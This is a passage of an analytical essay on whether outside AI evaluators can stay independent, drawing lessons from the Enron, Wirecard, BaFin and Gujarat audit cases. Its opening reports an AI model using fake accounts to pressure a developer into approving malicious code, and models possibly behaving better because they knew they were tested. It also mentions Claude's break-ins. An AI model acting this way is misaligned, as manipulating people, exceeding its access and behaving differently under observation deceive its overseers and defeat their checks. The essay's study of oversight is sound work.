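Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have had a similar disagreement. In a test by the institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree over whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested. Both agree on what the models did, so neither could settle the disagreement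 by proving that the other had lied.

Some apparent disagreements are about different questions. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in the late summer of 2026 and planned to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that AI companies are on course to impose an unprecedented level of risk on society. Benton is mainly writing about the systems that companies may build in the next couple of years, whereas Anthropic's "low" rating was for the models it had in July. Both could be right, though a reader who saw only the rating might feel safer than Benton thinks anyone should.

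### Accusations of concealment

Between 2024 and 2026, critics and former insiders also accused developers of withholding or misstating safety information. These accusations vary considerably in seriousness and strength of evidence.

The most direct accusation came from Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed the board's brief removal of Altman in 2023 and concluded that concerns about product safety or security were not the reason for it. That conclusion does not rebut Toner's claim, because the board could have received inaccurate information about safety and still have dismissed Altman for other reasons.

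In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used the model. After the article appeared, it confirmed that some of them had, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. The denial was false, but that alone doesn't show whether the spokesman knew this when he made it.

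In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early the previous year and taken details of its technology. OpenAI had told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI. It said the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and seemed to be a private individual with no link to a foreign government. In this case nobody disputes that the company knew about the breach and chose not to publish it, but there is disagreement about whether it had a duty to tell anyone else.

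Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish any safety documentation for it until some weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking a commitment to be open about its safety testing. Google said that it was meeting its public commitments and that the model had been through rigorous checks, including by outside testers. Publishing safety documentation late is a less serious form of withholding than publishing false documentation, but people were using the model before any was available.

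Anthropic has faced two complaints about how it presented information. One concerns a letter it sent to Congress after disclosing the break-ins by Claude, in which it wrote that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The facts of the break-ins were already public, but the complaint was that Anthropic had given lawmakers the most comfortable reading of them as if it were settled. Anthropic later retreated from the letter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled this better, while defending its overall safety record.

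The other complaint is about the phrase "but not yet by a factor of 2", which Anthropic used in the public version of its August report to qualify its claim that AI had significantly sped up its research. The confidential version was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

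Anthropic's wording was something like rounding in a convenient direction. It wasn't false, because it was consistent with the company's best estimate. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

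None of these cases involves a forged test result, and in several the company's answer is at least partly convincing. They resemble Enron's vague footnotes much more than Wirecard's forged bank letters. But we can't tell from this list how common concealment is, since successful concealment would not be on it. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, say the public knows about the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is a little too strong for OpenAI, because Hugging Face's own security team had noticed suspicious activity, but it holds better for Anthropic, whose break-ins went undetected for months.

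Even an honest disclosure may leave out a lot. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack in August 2026, and METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, published a separate investigation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and included little about the company's decisions or safety culture, while the outside investigation was far more revealing and alarming. Mowshowitz often criticizes the developers, and a thin report doesn't prove concealment. Still, the contrast suggests that who writes the account matters, even after a company has admitted the main facts.

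### Different remedies for different kinds of ignorance

Penalties and whistleblowing work best on facts that somebody knows. The threat of prison can deter a manager from forging a letter, and an employee who has seen the letter can report it if the law offers enough protection. Neither has much effect on a danger that nobody has discovered, although an employee can still warn that the company has stopped looking for dangers.

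Penalties can even do harm if they discourage developers from looking for problems. Anthropic found the break-ins by searching its own files. If every incident it found had brought a heavy fine, it would have had a good reason not to search 481 million more transcripts. A better law would punish a developer for failing to run required tests, keep records or report what it finds, and would be more lenient about the incidents it finds. This would also penalize deliberate ignorance without requiring proof of motive. A careless company could escape lightly by owning up, so the leniency shouldn't extend to the carelessness that caused the incident.

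Detecting selective presentation requires a reader who can see both the public and private versions. METR could tell that the public evidence gave too favorable a picture of Anthropic's monitoring because it had read the private report, and its agreement allowed it to say so. The same comparison helps to separate honest disagreement from concealment. A company that has misled the public can claim afterwards that it took a more optimistic view. That claim is believable if its internal documents are just as optimistic, but not if they are much gloomier.

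This check is limited because the company chooses what to hand over. METR could compare two versions of a report, but it would not have known if there were a third. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They judge that the top two levels aren't yet feasible. For now, evaluators can catch some misleading statements, but they can't rule out deception by a determined developer.

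When nobody understands a danger, outsiders contribute most by doing research and debating the results. They can design tests that the developer hasn't thought of, repeat its experiments, and publish their reasons when they disagree, as METR did. If both sides say in advance what evidence would change their minds, a bad result is harder to explain away later. Evaluators need independence even if the developer is honest, because people who share a developer's assumptions tend to look for danger in the same places.

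## Does it bias a watchdog to depend on the company it checks?

Auditor dependence means an auditor's need for something that the audited company controls, most obviously fees. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing its accounts and $27 million for other work, such as consulting and tax advice. The $52 million was about 0.6 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, and the firm could easily have survived without it. But Enron was by far the largest client of Andersen's Houston office, and the career of David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, depended on keeping it.

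### Andersen and EY

Partners at other accounting firms have similar reasons to hold on to a client. *Accounting's Big Lie*, from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington campaign group, quotes a former audit partner who wrote that a partner's job security comes mainly from his or her list of clients. PwC partners told one of their auditors in 2014 to build relationships "where the client would never want to leave PwC". POGO wants to change how auditors are chosen and paid, and it picked striking examples, but the accounting firm Grant Thornton made much the same point to regulators in 2011, writing that no partner wants to be the one who loses a big client.

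While under this pressure, Andersen made some generous decisions about Enron's accounts. It proposed corrections to the 1997 accounts that would have cut the year's profit from $105 million to $54 million. Enron declined to make them, and Andersen approved the accounts anyway. Andersen's chief executive later told Congress that the $51 million difference was small compared with Enron's profit in a normal year.

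In February 2001 senior Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, and decided to do so. According to an internal email written the next day, they talked about Fastow's conflict of interest and Enron's aggressive use of mark-to-market accounting, and noted that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year.

In March 2001, Andersen stopped Carl Bass from advising on the Enron audit after Enron's chief accounting officer complained about him. Bass belonged to the group of experts that Andersen's auditors consulted on difficult accounting questions. He had objected to several of Enron's transactions, including one with a Fastow partnership that seemed to him to have no substance. The partner in charge of a client could overrule the experts, and Duncan's team did so more than once. Documents that a congressional committee released in 2002 show that the team's files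 had also recorded Bass as agreeing with treatments he had opposed.

Bass's removal is better evidence of bias than the size of the fees, because it links the client's displeasure to a particular decision. But the bias may not have been innocent. Duncan's notes for a February 1999 meeting with Enron's directors described some of the company's accounting practices as high-risk, so he knew they were near the limit of what was acceptable. Even a fully independent auditor would not have caught everything, since Enron concealed from Andersen the cash that backed Chewco.

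The evidence that dependence biased EY is weaker. Wirecard's fees were small for a firm of EY's size. A team led by the accountant Martin Wambach examined the audits for the Bundestag's committee of inquiry and reported in April 2021 that EY had missed signs of fraud, had not fully applied professional guidelines and had relied on executives' word on important questions. These are failures of professional scepticism, the questioning attitude that auditing standards require.

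Wirecard also controlled an inquiry that EY needed. In 2016 an EY employee alleged fraud by Wirecard managers and said that one of them had tried to bribe an EY auditor in India. EY's forensic specialists began to investigate. Their work ended in 2018 after Marsalek, the board member who later disappeared, intervened, and EY continued to give Wirecard clean opinions.

EY says in its defence that it faced an elaborate fraud, with forged documents and conspirators in several countries. Its auditors may also have trusted Wirecard because most of Germany admired it. They were not sceptical enough, but no official finding establishes that they went easy on the company to keep its fees, so the case doesn't show that dependence was the cause.

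### How an honest auditor can lean towards a client

Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Harvard Business Review, 2002) that most biased auditing is unconscious rather than corrupt. People who want a certain answer look harder for evidence that supports it and scrutinise that evidence less. They don't notice themselves doing this, so they sincerely believe the result. On this account, threats of punishment achieve little, because auditors can't choose to correct a bias they aren't aware of.

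Loewenstein and colleagues had demonstrated the effect in the early 1990s. They gave pairs of people the same file from a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, in which the plaintiff was asking for $100,000. One person in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what the real judge had awarded, with a bonus for getting close. The plaintiffs' guesses were on average about $14,500 higher than the defendants'.

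In a later version by Linda Babcock, Loewenstein and others (1995), some pairs learned their roles before reading the file and others afterwards. Pairs who learned their roles first made guesses about $18,600 apart, and 28 per cent of them failed to settle. For pairs who read the file first, the gap was about $6,900 and 6 per cent failed to settle. Most of the bias therefore came from reading the evidence with a side already in mind, as an auditor with a client does when reading accounts.

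Professional auditors can show this bias too. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore describe a study in which 139 of them judged five ambiguous accounting problems. Half imagined that the company being audited had hired them, and half imagined that they had been hired by an outside company doing business with it. The first group was about 30 per cent more likely to find that the company's accounts followed the rules, even though the client relationship was hypothetical and no money changed hands.

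Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) also tested whether people believe their own biased judgments. Participants valued a fictional company on behalf of its buyer or its seller. Those on the seller's side gave higher values, even when the researchers paid them to match the estimate of impartial experts. This suggests that participants believed their valuations, because the payment should have closed the gap if they were only saying what their side wanted to hear.

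In a 2006 paper, Moore, Philip Tetlock and colleagues called the longer process "moral seduction". An auditor accepts one slightly doubtful treatment, then finds it awkward to reject a similar one the next year, because that would mean admitting the earlier decision was wrong. Each step is small enough to defend. This fits Andersen's years at Enron quite well, although Bass's removal was a larger and more deliberate step than the theory requires.

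These experiments leave out much of what is supposed to keep auditors honest. Participants usually worked alone, for an hour or so, with no colleague reviewing their judgments and no lawsuit to fear. Ronald King (2002) found in a laboratory auditing game that the bias faded when the players acting as auditors belonged to a group with its own norms. An accounting firm might reduce its auditors' bias in the same way, unless its norm is to keep clients happy. The law professor Richard Kaplan, whom POGO quotes, recalled that when he was a junior auditor, making trouble for a client was "the road to professional oblivion".

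### Do higher fees go with softer audits?

If dependence biases auditors, company accounts should show signs of it. From 2001, American companies had to disclose what they paid their auditors, so researchers could look for those signs in thousands of audits instead of a few famous failures.

In a study of 3,074 companies, Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson (2002) found that those that bought more non-audit services from their auditors were more likely to meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, a common sign that managers have adjusted the figures. These companies also had larger discretionary accruals, the part of profit that rests on managers' estimates and that ordinary business doesn't explain. Companies that paid more for the audit itself showed the opposite pattern. Other researchers soon found that the results depended heavily on how one measured accruals.

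When an auditor doubts that a company will survive the coming year, it must add a "going concern" warning to its opinion, which no client wants. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K.R. Subramanyam (2002) looked directly at auditors' decisions on whether to give this warning to 1,158 companies in financial distress. They found no sign that auditors with higher fees, for audits or for other work, were less willing to give it.

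Enron's importance to one office makes an earlier study by J. Kenneth Reynolds and Jere Francis (2000) especially relevant. They examined more than 6,000 clients of the five largest accounting firms and measured how much each mattered to the local office that audited it. If offices favoured the clients they depended on most, those clients should have had laxer audits. Reynolds and Francis found that these important clients reported more conservatively, if anything, and suggested that auditors take more care over a large client because a failure there would do the most damage.

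The economist Linda DeAngelo set out the theory behind this in 1981. An auditor with many clients has a lot to lose if it is caught favouring one of them, because the others pay for its good reputation. Their fees work like a deposit that the auditor forfeits if it cheats. Andersen lost those fees, and nearly everything else, in 2002. Yet that risk hadn't deterred the Houston team, perhaps because Duncan stood to lose his main client if he was strict, while the harm from being lenient would fall mostly on his 85,000 colleagues.

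The two kinds of research conflict less than they seem to. The experiments show that a tie can bias judgment when nothing else restrains it, and the archival studies suggest that lawsuits, reviewers and reputation usually provided some restraint at large American firms. The archival studies also measure averages, so they could easily miss a few disastrous audits among thousands of decent ones. And because clients choose and pay all the auditors in these studies, the studies can't show how auditors would behave without that arrangement.

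### The Gujarat experiment

Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat were able to change the arrangement itself. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The audits covered pollution, but the set-up resembled financial auditing. Gujarat required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions during the year and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor, often for less than proper measurements would have cost.

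The experiment ran for two years, 2009 and 2010, and covered 473 factories. By lottery, 240 of them kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers and the regulator changed several things at once:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory could no longer choose a friendly one.
2. They paid all these auditors a fixed fee from a common pool.
3. They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards.
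4. In the second year they also paid auditors more if their readings had proved accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, as one would expect if they were choosing numbers rather than measuring pollution.

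Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a factory as complying when it wasn't. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the difference remained when the researchers compared reports from the same firm. So the new system changed how auditors behaved, and didn't merely bring in more honest ones. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation compared with the other group, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

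This is the strongest evidence that dependence on the party being checked can corrupt a check, because the lottery rules out most other explanations. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, pooled payment or repeat measurements, since auditors got all three at once. Independent payment without the repeat measurements might have achieved much less.

In Gujarat, an engineer with the right instrument could check whether a reading was true, and the regulator could order a factory to close. AI evaluators can likewise repeat some tests, such as measuring how often a model completes a hacking task, but they have no instrument that can show whether a model has harmful aims. In the United States, they also have no regulator like Gujarat's to back them.

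### What AI evaluators need from developers

*How can we prevent another Enron, or worse?* (Moore and Bazerman, 2012) names three threats to an auditor's independence: wanting to keep the client, selling it other services, and hoping for a job there. All three have counterparts in AI evaluation, though money matters less in some of them.

Evaluators fund their work in quite different ways. METR describes its arrangements on its website. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) and Epoch AI's *Funders* describe those of two other evaluators. Epoch AI is a research institute that also builds tests of AI ability. In September 2026, Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting firm, as the first outside organisation to place evaluators inside Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

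| Evaluator | Payment from AI developers | Other money and ties |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Accepts none | Lives on donations; gets large amounts of free model use from developers |
| Apollo Research | Generally asks for a market-rate fee, which can't depend on the result | Refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates; keeps staff with a financial interest off the evaluation |
| Epoch AI | Has done work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic | Gets most of its money from donors; holds some AI and chip shares |
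| Accenture | Anthropic funds the work directly | Is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool |

METR refuses payment, which removes the tie that people most associate with Andersen. Apollo reasons that evaluation should grow into an ordinary profession whose members get paid. A fee that doesn't depend on the result is a weak safeguard by itself. Andersen's audit fee didn't formally depend on a clean opinion either, but the prospect of next year's fee still gave the firm a reason to please Enron.

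The same is true of access, which every evaluator in the table needs. An evaluator can pay to use a released model, but only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model or to the company's internal records. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could cost them access to future models. The co-authors at METR and Apollo are partly acknowledging their own position.

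METR has been fairly open about this. An early statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, explained that developers had given METR non-public access and computing credits but no formal commitments on access. Its founder, Beth Barnes, later wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and pointed to the free model access that several developers provided even when METR wasn't evaluating anything for them. At that time METR was also willing to take donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits, but it has since barred such donations.

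There is some evidence that criticism doesn't automatically end access. Anthropic gave METR extensive unpublished data in the autumn of 2026, even though METR had criticised one of its risk reports that May. But Anthropic presents itself as unusually open to scrutiny, and a less patient developer might behave differently. An evaluator that depends on access also has to guess how a developer will react to criticism, and may be more cautious than it needs to be.

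Developers can also control what an evaluator publishes. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared that evaluators working inside the companies could carry trade secrets to rivals.

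This fear is reasonable, but one measure under discussion could make dependence worse. It would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If the rule covered whole organisations, an evaluator that now deals with several developers would depend on the goodwill of just one.

Epoch AI has had trouble with a contract that restricted what it could say. OpenAI paid it to develop FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. Epoch didn't disclose OpenAI's role until December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model's score on the test. Some mathematicians who had contributed problems hadn't known who was paying. Epoch said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the relationship earlier and that it should have negotiated better terms. Readers couldn't take the relationship into account when judging the score, though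 the episode doesn't show that the score was wrong. Epoch now promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry.

### Donors can create dependence too

An evaluator that refuses developers' money needs other funders. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. Its supporters include large foundations, individual donors and Britain's AI Security Institute, so it probably doesn't rely on any one of them as Duncan relied on Enron.

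The gifts that Epoch AI lists with amounts total about $50 million since 2022, and about $48 million of that came from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving. The list leaves out small gifts and income from contracts, so Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch's income is somewhat lower than these figures suggest, but it is still far greater than Enron's share of Andersen's revenue.

Depending on a donor like Coefficient Giving differs from depending on the company being audited, since Coefficient Giving doesn't sell AI models. A donor's funding can still matter if the donor has also invested in a developer. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor, gave Epoch $600,000 in 2025 and had led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He has also warned for many years that AI could cause human extinction, so it isn't clear which way he would push Epoch if he tried to influence it.

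Donors who care strongly about AI's dangers could bias an evaluator towards alarm. Evaluators that raise money by warning of catastrophe have some reason to find signs of one, and people who believe in the danger are more likely to want to work for them. Andersen's dependence on Enron biased it only towards leniency. An AI evaluator can need both a developer's goodwill and a worried donor's money, and the resulting biases won't necessarily cancel out.

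### The dispute over METR's ties

METR's personal ties to developers became a public issue in September 2026, after Amodei suggested it as an example of the evaluators that developers should let inside their companies. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing safety groups too close to the leading developers. Critics also pointed to links with effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety.

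In one case Curi describes, a lead investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended and that METR takes no funding from developers. The investigation was also much more critical of OpenAI than the company's own report, which is some evidence against favouritism.

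In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) compares METR with auditors. The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and that under such rules METR might have to step aside from Anthropic altogether.

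The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman extended the criticism to METR's peers in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). In September the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, issued an open letter on the conditions for evaluators inside AI companies, asking developers to use evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton backed the letter, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Bak-Coleman argues that many of the forum's members don't meet their own condition because they share funders, board members and former colleagues in the industry.

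The forum's independence standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on results. In a second article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman lists what he thinks it misses: recent employment at the developer, past consulting, pending job offers, family and friends, and donors with undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He adds that no such standard can remove the hope of future access.

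Job offers may be the most serious item on this list. Barnes wrote that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for AI companies, whose "skyrocketing" pay makes this difficult. An evaluator's employee may therefore be assessing a likely future employer that can pay several times as much. Moore and Bazerman's third threat was auditors taking jobs at the firms they audit, and the pay gap in AI can make that temptation stronger.

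METR's defenders answer that the field has always been small, and that the people best able to examine a frontier model have often helped to build one. Benton, who moved from Anthropic to METR, knows how Anthropic does its safety work, which is useful for checking it. But Benton may also share assumptions with the people who do that work, or be friends with them. Simple loyalty is unlikely to be a problem, because Benton has publicly criticized AI companies.

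METR's reviews of Anthropic don't settle whether its friendships bias its judgement. In the 2026 reviews, METR accepted that the present risk was low but criticised the evidence. A sceptic could say that a dependent evaluator would do just this, because criticism of the evidence harms a developer much less than a verdict that its models are unsafe. A defender could say that the risk really was low. The reviews fit both explanations, and to tell them apart we would need to see whether METR reported a high risk when there was one.

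### Losing one of a handful of clients

Andersen had thousands of clients, but there are only a few frontier AI developers. DeAngelo's argument about reputation depends on the auditor having many clients. If an accounting firm angers one client by being strict, it still has the rest, and they value its strictness. An evaluator that angers one developer may lose access to a large part of the field it studies.

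Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. If an evaluator earned all its fees in equal shares from the six companies that signed the White House accord, each would supply almost 17 per cent, which is over both limits. The evaluator would need at least seven equal clients to get below 15 per cent and eleven to get below 10. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI might need a higher threshold, which would be practical but would relax the safeguard where dependence is greatest.

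A big professional firm avoids this problem because it has plenty of other business. Accenture, for example, would survive losing Anthropic's evaluation contract. But such a firm is also likely to be a customer, supplier or partner of the developer, as Accenture is. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the embedded evaluation work, according to Stanciuc. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, and that it was paying directly because neither existed yet.

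Evaluators also have some power because they are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. A developer that dropped METR after a bad review would face questions from journalists and would struggle to find a replacement with the same standing. Enron could have hired another large accounting firm much more easily. This protection is strongest for the best-known evaluators, and a small specialist group that lost access might attract no attention.

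### Does uncertainty make dependence more dangerous?

According to the research on bias, self-interest sways judgment more when evidence is ambiguous, and evidence about AI is often more ambiguous than evidence about a bank balance. If much AI risk is unknown to everyone, as one objection holds, that uncertainty weakens some lessons from Enron and Wirecard but could strengthen the lesson about dependence.

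The first step of this argument has good support. In experiments from the 1990s, the psychologist Christopher Hsee found that irrelevant but tempting considerations influenced people more when the relevant facts were vague than when they were exact. The 139 auditors also judged ambiguous cases, and a 30 per cent difference would be unlikely if they had been checking whether two columns of figures added up.

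In Gujarat, auditors falsified soot readings on a huge scale, even though a soot reading is a precise number. They didn't need ambiguity, because almost nobody checked their work. So dependence can corrupt a watchdog by biasing its honest judgment or by rewarding a false report that nobody is likely to expose. Uncertainty about AI makes both easier, because it leaves more room for wishful interpretation and makes a wrong conclusion harder to disprove afterwards.

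Concern for their reputation seems to have been the main thing keeping many auditors honest, but it works only if people eventually find out who was right. Andersen's opinions looked indefensible once Enron had restated its accounts. This pressure is weaker for AI evaluators. If an evaluator calls a model's risk low and no disaster follows, nobody learns whether the judgment was sound or lucky, because even a model with a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster usually won't cause one.

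But the argument doesn't establish which way AI evaluators will lean. Ambiguous evidence leaves them open to every influence on them, including donors' fears, their own convictions and the wish to publish something striking. The argument supports the claim that evaluators' circumstances will affect their conclusions more than an auditor's circumstances would affect a count of cash. Showing that evaluators will be too kind to developers requires separate evidence.

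Researchers could look for that evidence by adapting the study of the 139 auditors. They could give experienced evaluators the same anonymised test results and safety arguments, telling half that the developer had commissioned the review and half that an insurer had. If the first group rated the model safer, dependence would be biasing judgments even where nobody knows the right answer.

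## Were the supervisors captured, and could AI supervisors be?

Unlike an auditor, a supervisor doesn't have to win clients. BaFin is funded by compulsory levies on financial companies, so Wirecard couldn't threaten to take its business elsewhere. Yet in 2019 BaFin stopped investors from making new bets against Wirecard's shares, and asked prosecutors to investigate two of the journalists who were questioning the company's accounts. To many critics this looked like supervisory capture, in which a supervisor comes to favour the interests or share the outlook of the companies it supervises.

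### How capture works

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, and pay politicians for it with votes and money. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but people now credit him with the idea. In his account, officials favour the industry out of material interest. They may hope for well-paid jobs in the industry, and their agency's budget may depend on legislators whose campaigns the industry helps to fund. Stigler thought capture happened "as a rule", which an anniversary essay in ProMarket calls an overclaim.

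Officials with nothing to gain can also come to adopt the companies' views if most of what they know comes from the companies. An agency may lack the means to question what a company sends it, or may receive so much technical material that it can't find the important parts.

Supervisors may also come to see the world as the industry does. Kwak (2014) argues in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* that officials tend to side with people who belong to their own group, have high status or move in the same social circles. In 2010, staff from America's new consumer finance agency visited a large financial institution. An employee of the institution's regular government supervisor was also in the room, and when an executive mistook this person for one of the agency's staff, the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

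A supervisor can also fail without being captured, because it has too few people or no legal power to act. More money and stronger powers will help such an agency, but a captured one may use them on the industry's behalf. The two problems can worsen each other, since an agency with few experts has to rely more on the companies' experts.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss complain that people diagnose capture far too readily. They compare the usual evidence to a bitter argument between a father and son days before the father's murder, which makes the son a suspect but isn't enough to convict him. They say that showing capture requires explaining what the public interest was, and showing that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry intended this shift and did enough to help cause it. The shift must also be consistent or repeated.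 They call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if it isn't.

Capture through a shared outlook is especially hard to prove by this standard, because people always have several reasons for what they believe. Kwak (2016) concedes this in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*.

### BaFin takes Wirecard's side

On 18 February 2019 BaFin banned investors worldwide from opening or increasing short positions in Wirecard for two months. It had never done this for a single company before, according to BloombergQuint's *Germany Bans New Wirecard Short Sales in Unprecedented Move*. Wirecard's shares had fallen 40 per cent since 30 January, when the Financial Times began a series of reports on its accounting. European law allows such a ban if there is a serious threat to financial stability or market confidence, as Simmons & Simmons' *BaFin publishes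 short selling ban in Wirecard AG* (2019) explains. Germany's central bank had said a ban wasn't needed for financial stability, but BaFin imposed it to protect "market integrity", BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported.

In April 2019 BaFin asked Munich prosecutors to investigate a suspected "short attack", a scheme to drive down Wirecard's share price and profit from the fall (Bloomberg Law's *BaFin Asks Prosecutors to Investigate Wirecard Short Sellers* (2019)). Its complaint named several people, including the Financial Times journalists Dan McCrum and Stefania Palma. The prosecutors dropped the case against the two journalists in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed. They had found the reporting "fundamentally accurate", according to MarketBeat's *German prosecutors drop probe of journalists over Wirecard* (2020).

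The short seller Fraser Perring says he sent BaFin his findings on Wirecard in February 2016 and heard nothing until 2018, when he learned that he was himself under criminal investigation. Prosecutors dropped that case in March 2020, according to *Germany's long, lonely campaign* in Focus Malaysia.

The evidence that BaFin's staff had a material interest in protecting Wirecard is weak. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) found that a few members of the team that looked for market abuse had traded Wirecard shares or derivatives between 2018 and mid-2020. BaFin replied that a superior had reviewed every trade, but it didn't know which shares its employees held. None of the staff who supervised companies' accounts had traded in Wirecard. ESMA called the trading a possible conflict of interest but didn't find that it had affected any decision. In January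 2021 BaFin reported one of its own employees to prosecutors for selling Wirecard-linked securities the day before the company announced that €1.9 billion was missing. If the suspicion was right, the employee was trying to avoid losses from Wirecard's fall, which is different from protecting the company.

The information route has better support. Shortly before the ban, Wirecard's lawyers told the Munich prosecutors that Bloomberg journalists were trying to extort money from the company by threatening to join in the critical coverage. The prosecutors passed this on to BaFin, as the Bundestag's inquiry later heard. Bloomberg denied the story, and no evidence for it emerged. Deceiving a supervisor doesn't necessarily mean capturing it, and Wirecard deceived EY too. But BaFin acted within days on an unsupported allegation against Wirecard's critics, while it left detailed allegations against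 Wirecard to a slow examination by FREP, the private panel that checked company accounts.

BaFin did have an honest reason to suspect Wirecard's critics, because in 2008 some of them had turned out to be hiding bets against the company's shares. BaFin also asked FREP to examine Wirecard's accounts in the same month as it imposed the ban, which a fully captured supervisor would have been unlikely to do.

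Germany's wish for a successful technology company may explain why BaFin believed Wirecard more readily than its critics. The opposition parties on the Bundestag committee blamed a "siege mentality" towards foreigners, political cronyism and "the longing for a digital national champion", according to BloombergQuint's *German Siege Mentality Blamed for Failures in Wirecard Scandal*. The harshest allegations against Wirecard came from a British newspaper and foreign short sellers. Angela Merkel, then chancellor, had lobbied for Wirecard on a visit to China in 2019, although she testified that it got no special treatment (MarketBeat's *German finance minister, auditors faulted in Wirecard probe* (2021)).

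### What the two inquiries established

ESMA examined how BaFin and FREP had supervised Wirecard's financial reports. It concluded that both bodies had enough skilled staff for the case, so a lack of resources is a poor explanation for their failure. It found gaps in their powers and poor communication inside BaFin, where the team responsible for company accounts missed important press reports and didn't hear of complaints in time. ESMA did not assess BaFin's short-selling ban, so its review is not evidence that BaFin was wrong to impose it.

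ESMA judged that BaFin only "partially met" expectations on independence. BaFin conceded that its exchange with the finance ministry was unprecedented in frequency and detail, and it sometimes told the ministry its plans before acting. ESMA found no evidence that the ministry had tried to steer BaFin, but couldn't rule it out because it had no full list of their phone calls and no account of what they discussed.

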